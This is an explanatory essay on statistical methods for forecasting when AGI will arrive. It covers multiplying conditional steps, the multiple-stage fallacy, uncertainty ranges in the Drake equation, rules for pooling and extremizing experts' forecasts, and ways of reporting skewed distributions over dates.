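Forecasters already make adjustments like these, usually by intuition. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland moved the model's median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction to the previous model's output and thought it had been right. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of full coding automation by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. A forecaster would get about the same results as Halstead by giving the model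 an 80% chance of being sound and assuming that, if it is not, full coding automation has a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035.

Forecasters still need this step when they combine several models. When Epoch AI reviewed the main timeline models, it published weights showing how much its staff trusted each one, but warned that the weighted results did not necessarily match what the staff believed after considering everything.

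### Chains of steps

Some forecasters break an event into steps that all have to succeed, and multiply their probabilities. If there are ten independent steps and each has a 60% chance, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6^10, or 0.6%.

Now suppose the steps share a cause. Perhaps AI research turns out to be either easy or hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, every step has a 95% chance, and if it is hard, every step has a 25% chance. Each step considered alone still has a 60% chance, but the chance that all ten succeed is

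0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.25^10 = 30%,

which is about fifty times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the research is easy.

Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. Every success is evidence that the research is easy, so the conditional probabilities rise quickly from 60% for the first step to 80%, 90% and 94%, then stay near 95%. Their product is 30%.

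People find it hard to combine the probabilities of several steps in their heads. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Trump had passed four of the stages by late March 2016, and his chance of winning on prediction markets was 75%. If he had still had a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages, it would have been 25%. A low probability may have been reasonable in August, but after Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the fifth was higher than 50%.

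Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and identifies three causes. People estimate each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, or they assume it but adjust too little. They overlook other routes to the same result, so they treat optional steps as required. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding more steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether.

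Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) as a bad example. Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used conditional probabilities, and he argues that two alleged failures are little evidence of how well the method usually works. Businesses routinely estimate what share of customers will complete each stage of a purchase, and do better than if they guessed the final figure directly.

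That is a good argument for the method where data exist. A shop can count how many of the people who reached the checkout paid, so it measures the conditional probability directly. Nobody can observe many worlds that have invented AGI algorithms and count how many went on to build cheap robots. For AGI, listing the steps is useful for finding obstacles, but the product of their probabilities deserves much less trust.

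The underlying problem can also arise without this method. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, overestimating an event's probability by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works.

### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

The best-known use of the method for AGI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The event it forecasts is demanding. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to mean at most $25 an hour, including any robot body. They also required the AI to be in use on a large scale.

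Each probability below assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Companies greatly expand production of chips and power | 46% | 99% |
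| Regulation does not delay it past the date | 70% | 90% |
| Warnings or caution from AI itself do not | 90% | 95% |
| War does not | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and ask whether their own framework is a trick. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that their probabilities really are conditional. For example, in a world that was not on course for AGI, they would have given a much lower chance of expanding chip production and a lower chance of war. They also cite the 41% for 2100 as evidence that the framework can produce high probabilities given enough time.

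They suggest that readers who think some steps are correlated keep the estimate for the least likely of those steps and set the others to 100%. If the first five steps were perfectly correlated, only the 16% for running costs would remain from those five, and the total would rise from 0.4% to 6%. Even if all ten steps were correlated, the total couldn't exceed 16%, because a chain can't be more likely than its least likely step. Anyone who forecasts a higher total would have to think that the 16% is too low or that not every step is necessary.

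A commenter on the forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* compared its estimate to giving a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average, on the grounds that each of the five has to be above average. The right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, more efficient algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, and more capable AI could work with cruder robots.

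The authors replied that their probabilities were conditional, but the commenter pointed out that this does not answer the objection. In the example, each quantity has a 1 in 2 chance of being above average whatever the others do, so 1 in 32 is the correct product of conditional probabilities. But that is the chance that all five are above average, which is not the chance in question. The authors' better reply is that some requirements cannot replace one another. For example, an AI that costs $1,000 an hour to run fails to meet the cost limit however good the robots are.

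The two sides agreed that they differed mainly over how much AI would speed up its own development. A large speed-up would make most of the technical steps more likely at once, like the easy research in the earlier example. Suppose a reader gives a large speed-up a 25% chance and thinks each of the ten steps would then be 90% likely, but otherwise accepts 0.4% for all ten together. The overall probability is 0.25 × 0.9^10 + 0.75 × 0.004, or 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider such a speed-up unlikely, because steam engines, electricity and computer chips each helped to improve themselves without causing a sudden jump in progress.

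### Why products need ranges

The 16% for running costs shows another way multiplication can go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and that better hardware would make them at most 100 times more cost-efficient. If AGI needed exactly as much computing as a brain, it would still be about a thousand times too expensive in 2043. These central estimates alone would put the chance of meeting the cost limit at zero.

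But they were very unsure how much computing AGI would need, giving an 80% chance that it was within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. A bell curve that wide gives about a 17% chance that AGI needs less than a thousandth of the brain's computing, which would close the gap. That is close to their 16%, and it comes entirely from the uncertainty around the central estimate.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found the same problem in a famous calculation about extraterrestrial life. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

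N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of habitable planets where life develops, the fraction of those where intelligence then develops, the fraction of intelligent civilizations that people could detect, and the number of years they remain detectable. Researchers usually put in one number for each factor and often get a large N. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that result and the absence of any sign of other civilizations.

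Using a single number for each uncertain factor can make an outcome look far too unlikely, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the chance of intelligent life around a star is the product of nine factors, and each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

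The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations. When the inputs are ranges, however, a few combinations of high values produce enormous numbers and raise the average, while the median is only about 9. The average is therefore a poor guide to the chance that the galaxy is empty.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range based on current science. The widest range was for how readily life begins, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They found a 52% chance that N is below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, so an apparently empty sky should not be very surprising.

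The result depends heavily on the range for the origin of life, which they chose by judgment. But when they instead drew each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates, they still found a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Both calculations treat the factors as independent, though tests of two ways in which the factors might be linked showed only modest effects.

When factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so replacing single estimates with ranges does not change the average result. If each of the ten steps at 60% were independently either 95% or 25% likely, the chance of completing all ten would still be 0.6%. It rose to 30% because a shared cause made all the steps likely or unlikely together. Forecasters need ranges when factors share a cause, or when the question has a threshold, such as "at least one civilization"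 or "less than $25 an hour".

Turning a range of estimates back into a single probability also requires the right average. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied the Drake equation treatment to the chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. His best estimate, 1.6%, was the geometric mean of the simulated probabilities (the nth root of the product of n values). A critic on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, objected that this is the wrong average for different worlds we might be living in. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the chance of a catastrophe is 25.5%, but the geometric mean is about 7%, so an insurer who based prices on it should expect to lose money.

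## Pooling the forecasts of many people

The dispute over which average Bates should have used also arises when the numbers come from different people. Pooling means combining several people's probabilities or distributions into one. When each person gives a distribution over dates, there are two directions to average in, and the results can be very different.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

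Averaging probabilities means taking, for each year, the mean of the forecasters' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. Averaging years means taking, for each probability, the mean of the years in which the forecasters' curves reach it.

Suppose Carla spreads her belief evenly over 2027 to 2037, and David spreads his evenly over 2047 to 2067.

| Chance that the event has happened | Carla | David | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
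|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (earliest date) | 2027 | 2047 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 20% | 2029 | 2051 | 2031 | 2040 |
| 40% | 2031 | 2055 | 2035 | 2043 |
| 60% | 2033 | 2059 | 2051 | 2046 |
| 80% | 2035 | 2063 | 2059 | 2049 |
| 100% (latest date) | 2037 | 2067 | 2067 | 2052 |

Averaging probabilities gives two separate humps, each with half the probability, and no probability between them. Averaging years spreads the probability evenly from 2037 to 2052. Two-thirds of it then falls between 2037 and 2047, a decade that both forecasters rule out.

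Both methods put the mean date in mid-2044, but the standard deviation is about 13 years when people average probabilities and 4 when they average years. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, a tutorial, explains why. Averaging probabilities gives a pooled variance equal to the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, so disagreement about the date widens the result. Disagreement has no such effect when people average years. If David moved his whole forecast a century later, the pooled spread would still be 15 years.

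Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the two methods always give the same mean but averaging values (here, years) gives the lower variance. In their tests on economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, averaging values did better whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

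*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports a much less favorable result from 49 studies in which experts had also estimated quantities whose true values were known. Cooke tested whether the true values fell inside the pooled ranges about as often as they should. At the usual 5% level, the test rejected the average of values in 28 studies and the average of probabilities in only 2. But on a combined score that also rewards narrow ranges, the two methods nearly tied, averaging 0.14 and 0.15.

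The two results may differ because the experts differed. Economists forecasting next year's growth use mostly the same figures, so much of their disagreement is probably noise, which averaging should cancel. In Cooke's studies, only 26% of the experts passed the accuracy test individually. If most of them gave ranges that were too narrow, the average range would also be too narrow.

Nobody can run such a test on AGI forecasts yet. For cases like this, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing between averaging probabilities and averaging values according to what the disagreement means. They pooled four models' predictions of simulated epidemics. When the models disagreed about whether immunity wears off, averaging probabilities did better for 84% of simulated outcomes for total cases. Immunity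 either wears off or it doesn't, so a compromise between the two predictions fits neither possibility. Whether immunity wears off hardly affects the peak number of cases, so the models' predictions of the peak differed mainly because of their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. For the peak, averaging values did better for 54% of simulated outcomes, and for 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' estimates.

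Much of the disagreement about AGI resembles the question about immunity. Someone who expects AI to greatly speed up AI research may say 2030, and someone who expects a shortage of computing power to prevent this may say 2055. Averaging the years gives about 2042, which neither view supports, so it makes more sense to average their probabilities. Two people who share the first view and say 2030 and 2033 may differ only because of noise, and averaging their years does little harm. Howerton and colleagues note that analysts may need one method within a group of similar forecasts and another across groups.

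Averaging years also fails when even one forecaster thinks the event may never happen. If one forecaster out of ten gives "never" a 30% chance, that person's cumulative probability never rises above 70%, so the group has no average year for any higher probability.

### Three kinds of average

Besides the arithmetic mean and the median, many forecasters use the geometric mean of odds to pool probabilities. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Forecasters multiply the odds from all n forecasts, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (log-odds) and converting back gives the same result.

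| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 10% and 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |

When the lower of two forecasts drops from 1% to 0.1%, their arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of their odds falls by about two-thirds. Whether such a large fall is justified depends on how much the person who forecast 0.1% knows.

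Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each pooling rule is correct. The arithmetic mean is correct when one of several experts or models is right and nobody knows which, as with the fast and slow models in the grid of definitions and models. The geometric mean of odds is correct when, for example, two forecasters report the same evidence.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a different reason to average log-odds. It assumes that people's errors are symmetrical on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale, so averaging log-odds should roughly cancel the errors.

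Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if everyone agrees some news should double the odds, the pooled odds double whether people update before pooling or after. The arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks this property.

But the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, gives an example that applies well to dates. Three forecasters divide the future into three periods, and each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Applying it to the cumulative probabilities instead brings the total to 100%, but the middle period then gets 35% and the others 32.5%, even though the forecasters' views are symmetrical. The arithmetic mean gives each period a third.

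A commenter on the post replied with a simulation in which experts watch the same events but stop at different times. Those who watch longest tend to have the most extreme probabilities and the best information. Averaging log-odds gives them more influence, and this method beat the arithmetic mean across a wide range of settings.

The median protects against a single wild answer. In an example from another comment, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent buy, while the median is 1 in 100 million. But the outlier may be the only one with relevant knowledge. Suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every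 known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten numbers could be the same as in the lottery example, so any formula that uses only the numbers would give the same answer in both cases.

The evidence from short-term forecasting mostly favors the median and the geometric mean of odds over the arithmetic mean. Commenters on the post report that both do better on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools repeated runs of an AI forecaster, also found that the geometric mean of odds worked better, though it calls this preference empirical, not formal. If four runs give 95% and a fifth finds nothing and gives 50%, the arithmetic mean is 86% and the geometric mean of odds gives 91%. However, the arithmetic mean's squared error is guaranteed never to exceed the average of the individual squared errors.

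### Making the pooled forecast more extreme

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. Baron and colleagues use the formula

new probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

which raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2.5, a pooled forecast of 60% becomes 73%.

There are two reasons to move the average of many people's probabilities further from 50%. The first applies to the arithmetic mean but not the median. If the best estimate is 99%, an error can raise someone's answer by at most one point but can lower it by many, so the mean ends up too close to 50%. The second applies to every kind of average, including the median. People who know that they lack information give probabilities closer to 50%, but the group as a whole has more information than any member. If everyone says 60% on the basis of different evidence, someone who knew all of it should be more confident than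 60%.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula of this type on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula beat several widely used rules. But the best value of *a* varies, and Baron and colleagues later found cases in which it was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

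Extremizing, or pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, can also move it in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts start at 10%, see independent evidence, and both rise to 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, so together the evidence should multiply them by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. The pooled forecast should therefore be 50%, but extremizing would lower it below 25%.

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) extremize the average forecast, which means pushing it away from the prior, the forecast people would make without the experts' information. They measure how much accuracy each rule gains, as a share of what someone who knew everything the experts knew would gain. With two experts, the guaranteed share is at least 50% for picking one at random, 71% for averaging, and 76% for extremizing the average. The best factor by which to multiply the average's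 distance from the prior approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. These guarantees require that each extra expert's information adds less than the last, and the proofs cover estimates of a quantity, such as GDP growth, but not log-odds.

The case for extremizing is weaker for AGI because forecasters have no agreed prior, as the spread of Davidson's estimates shows, and because their information overlaps so much. According to Tammet and colleagues, two forecasters who share a prior of 50% and have independent evidence should multiply their odds, so two forecasts of 60% become 69%. If both are reporting the same evidence, the answer stays at 60%. Extremizing by mistake would make the pooled forecast overconfident. Applying a factor of 1.73 to a pooled curve turns 10% into 2% and 90% into 98%, so the range of dates that held 80% of the probability now holds about 96%.

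### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski tried several of these choices on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, whose published curves are arithmetic means. He started with the curve fitting. AI Impacts had fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through all three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve's value was 99.98%. Switching to curves that match every point exactly barely changed the pooled result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

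Replacing the mean with the median changed much more.

| Answers pooled | Average | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 50% year for FAOL is close to the published 2116. The 80% year is so late because some respondents give FAOL almost no chance for centuries. If a quarter of a group stays near zero, the mean can't rise above about 75%, however sure the rest are. The median doesn't depend on how far answers are from the middle, so it starts below the mean, which a confident minority pulls up early on, and later overtakes it. The merged forecast gives half its weight to answers about FAOL, yet it reaches 80% seven years before the mean for HLMI alone.

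Apart from unusual cases, the median also gives the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. With an odd number of forecasters, more than half give the event at least a 50% chance by 2073 exactly when more than half have median years no later than 2073. Adamczewski chose the median for this reason, but he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. A median curve is also easy to misread as showing agreement. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 25% to 100% that the event would happen by 2103.

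He could not use the geometric mean of odds because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves gave probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, so a single one makes the pooled forecast 0%, whatever the other forecasts are. A probability of 100% means infinite odds and makes the pooled forecast 100%. If both appear, the product of the odds is zero times infinity, which is undefined. More precise arithmetic would distinguish some of the curves' probabilities from 0% and 100%, but many respondents had entered 0% or 100% themselves.

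One remedy is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement chosen. Suppose five people say 40% and five say 0%. The geometric mean of odds gives 7.6% if each 0% is replaced with 1%, 2.5% if it is replaced with 0.1%, and 0.8% if it is replaced with 0.01%. Adamczewski found that the survey's arithmetic means roughly matched the geometric mean of odds when every answer below 10% was raised to 10% and every answer above 90% was lowered to 90%. He considers those limits too severe, since the survey itself asked for the years in which the chance would be 10% and 90%.

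### Weighting experts by test questions

All these rules can give some people more weight than others. In the method that Roger Cooke developed, experts answer test questions from their own field along with the real ones. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. It works like this:

1. Each expert gives a range of values for every quantity, such as a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point.
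2. The analyst checks how often the true values fall where they should. If someone's 90% ranges contain only five of ten true values, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 600 attempts.
3. The analyst also measures how informative the ranges are, since an expert could contain every true value by giving enormous ranges.
4. Experts who do well on both measures get more weight. The method then averages their probabilities, not their values, as TU Delft's *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles* explains.

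Performance weighting had the best combined score in 40 of the 49 studies, although Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and to compare the methods, which favors performance weighting. The statistical test rejected performance weighting in 3 studies and equal weighting in about as many, but the ranges from performance weighting were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting.

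Studies typically use about ten test questions. Good test questions for AGI are hard to find, because no comparable technology has arrived often enough for analysts to test people on its date. Analysts could ask about next year's benchmark scores, but someone who predicts those well may have no special knowledge of when machines will do every job. They can't ask about earlier arrivals of AGI because there haven't been any, and even if there had been, people might not agree on the dates.

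Past accuracy is the strongest known predictor of future accuracy, according to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), but measuring it takes weeks or months of resolved questions, even in an ordinary tournament. The study tests a substitute, in which a language model scores forecasters' written reasons for signs of good and bad reasoning. Among 1,770 forecasters, the scores had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy, and they identified weak forecasters better than they identified the best ones. An analyst could use this method to screen AGI forecasts, but the evidence for which signs matter comes from resolved tournament questions, and it is unknown whether the same signs matter for events decades away.

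### Pooling people who mean different events

Every rule so far assumes that the forecasters are predicting the same event. The median of the dates that Kokotajlo, Patel, Ord and Erdil give for AGI is 2035, but they use the term for different events, including AI that equals top experts, AI that could take over the world and the full automation of remote work, so the median is not a forecast for any one of them.

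The arithmetic mean at least has an interpretation here, because it follows the weighting rule for sharpenings, but the weights depend on how many people happened to use each definition. Suppose three people put the chance of remote-work AI by 2040 at 80%, 70% and 60%, and two others put the chance of machines that can do every task by then at 20% and 10%. The mean of all five forecasts is 48%. If a sixth person gives remote-work AI a 70% chance, the mean rises to 52%, even though the new forecast equals the existing average for remote-work AI.

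Adamczewski merges the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions, though he acknowledges that their wordings differ, and he resamples the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. He argues that the questions are so similar that people should in principle give the same answer to both, so it is legitimate to treat them as two framings of one question. AI Impacts already merges the answers of people who named a year with those of people who gave a probability, and he thinks anyone who objects to merging across framings should object to that too.

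He also expects one headline figure to spread regardless of what the researchers publish, and argues that publishing two lets people pick the one that suits them. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He still wants the separate results to be available, and is only moderately confident that merging them is an improvement.

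People who name a year and people who name a chance have read the same definition, so merging their answers averages two ways of measuring one belief. The argument that consistency requires also merging the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is weaker, because nobody knows whether respondents pictured the same event for both. If the gap between the forecasts comes from the order of the questions, merging averages out a distortion, but if some respondents were dating the disappearance of the last human job, the merged date of 2073 mixes forecasts of two events. Howerton and colleagues likewise warn that inconsistent definitions of an outcome can create discrepancies between models.

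Pooling forecasts within each definition first is therefore safer. Readers who need one number can still combine the results using their own weights, whereas they couldn't recover the separate results from a merged figure. Pooling this way also exposes contradictions, such as a harder event that comes out as more likely than an easier one. In the example with five forecasters, the pooled chances are 70% for remote work and 15% for every task.

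## Reporting a wide distribution over dates

Forecasters who have pooled their views on one definition of AGI still have a whole probability distribution to report, and most readers will remember a single year from it. Which year they remember matters a great deal because AGI forecasts are usually skewed, with a lot of probability in the next few years and the rest spread thinly over decades.

### Mode, median, interval and mean

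In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord examined Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier, but the distribution still shows how much each of these summaries leaves out.

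Kokotajlo's most likely year for the event was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of happening by then. Someone who hears "most likely in 2028" will probably think he expected it by that date. The mode also depends on how finely one divides time, as Ord's breakdown by US presidential term shows. The last column is the hazard rate, calculated from Ord's figures.

| Period | Chance of arrival | Hazard rate |
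|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later or never | 24% | |

The most likely single year is in the current term, but the next term has the most total probability. The hazard rate also falls after January 2033, so Kokotajlo apparently thought that if the event had not happened by then, something was probably holding it back.

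The median is less misleading, but it doesn't show the spread. Ord thinks almost anyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to less than one year and another 10% to more than 25. Ord adds that when a forecast names a year, most people think they can start complaining once that year arrives if the event hasn't happened.

An 80% interval shows the spread of a forecast but not how the probability is distributed within it. Kokotajlo's interval covers more than 23 years, yet he gave a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033.

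A forecast that gives "never" any probability has no mean, or an infinite one if "never" counts as infinitely far away. A forecaster can instead average over just the cases in which the event happens, but that mean depends on the latest dates, which nobody can estimate well. According to a commenter on the forum version of Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for artificial superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Suppose the dates in the latest 10% of his distribution average 2300. If he changed that average to 3000, the mean would move 70 years later, but the mode, the median and the interval would not change.

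Newspapers mixed up these summaries when they reported in late 2025 and early 2026 that Kokotajlo's team had delayed its forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that several of them compared the team's old mode with the date its new model gives when every input is set to its median, which can be far from the median of the simulated dates. The articles also presented this date as Kokotajlo's view, although the inputs were Eli Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026.

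The team had contributed to this confusion by building its scenario around the mode, the single most likely year. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In the comments on Ord's essay, a reader called it a bit disingenuous to pick the most likely year. A member of the team replied that any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles is a fair choice if the writers are open about it. The reader answered that many people would still dismiss the forecasters once 2027 had passed. The team was open about its choice, but many people who heard the title never saw the explanation.

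### Dates that come with a condition

A median can also leave out the futures in which the event does not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if they do. The unconditional chance for any year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

| By | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
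|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so linear interpolation gives an unconditional median of about 2057, seven years later than the conditional median most readers will remember. The remaining 20% covers both "after 2100" and "never", and the published figures don't show how it is split between them.

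This result is only a rough guide, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers. Suppose three panelists give chances of 90%, 80% and 40% that a majority will agree before 2100, and chances of 50%, 20% and 80% that, if it does, it will agree by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives unconditional chances for 2050 of 45%, 16% and 32%, with a median of 32%. The institute could avoid the problem by calculating each person's unconditional distribution before taking the median.

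Other conditions are easier to miss. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the best ones in the world without AI. Someone might put the chance at 55% if there is no slowdown, but also see a 30% chance of a slowdown that would cut it to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 42%, so an event that is likely if there is no slowdown is less likely than not overall.

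### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues mainly that when experts keep disagreeing, the right response is a broad distribution over dates. He thinks nobody should be as sure as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February 2025 that AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data center would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

Ord gives two reasons for a wide distribution. First, when equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other's judgment to be better about half the time. A forecaster who is nearly certain of a date within five years has to believe that almost everyone who expects a later one is mistaken, including people from fields the forecaster knows little about. Second, many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast when AI could replace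 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks it is reasonable to average the three, which gives a wider distribution than is typical of the individual forecasts.

That comparison matters because all three were answering the same question. Some of the disagreement about "AGI" comes from people having different events in mind, and that part of the disagreement is not a reason to widen a forecast for one event.

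Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He gave the same numbers in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, and said he could not rule out a date nine months away.

The argument depends on how far people should defer to those who disagree with them. Another commenter on Ord's essay gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Taking other experts' views into account only slightly widens this person's distribution and moves the median slightly later. It also raises the chance of a very early date, because some of those experts expect AGI even sooner. The commenter usually states a view close to the one held before deferring, to avoid a cascade in which people defer to opinions that were themselves copied from others.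 This is a good reason to publish both views when they differ. A survey that collected only the views people hold after deferring would count the most influential forecasters many times over.

Counting how many people hold each view is also a poor way to decide who is a peer on a given question. Someone who has studied the evidence on AI research closely may have good reason to give less weight to an expert who hasn't. But careful people who know that evidence still disagree. After METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam argues from company data that forecasts of this kind are badly wrong about what AI can do in real work. METR's report moved many forecasts earlier but didn't bring them closer to each other, which supports Ord's view.

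The same commenter thinks most people should focus on early dates, partly because the commenter gives them a high probability. Fewer people are also working on those cases, the world will have changed less by then, and the risks are greater. Work aimed at an early arrival also tends to remain useful if AGI comes late. Ord agrees that such work has special advantages, but not that everyone should do it. He sees about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results loses about a fifth of its expected value. Even a project that loses half can be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. Ord and the commenter disagree about how likely an early date is and how to use a distribution, but neither gives a reason to report a narrower one.

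### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

A forecaster might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to AGI by 2040. The probability alone doesn't show that the coin forecast rests on long experience with coins, while a single new report could change the AGI forecast.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, therefore uses two scales. One is for likelihood, and its 2010 guidance note for authors ties each term to a range of probabilities:

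| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
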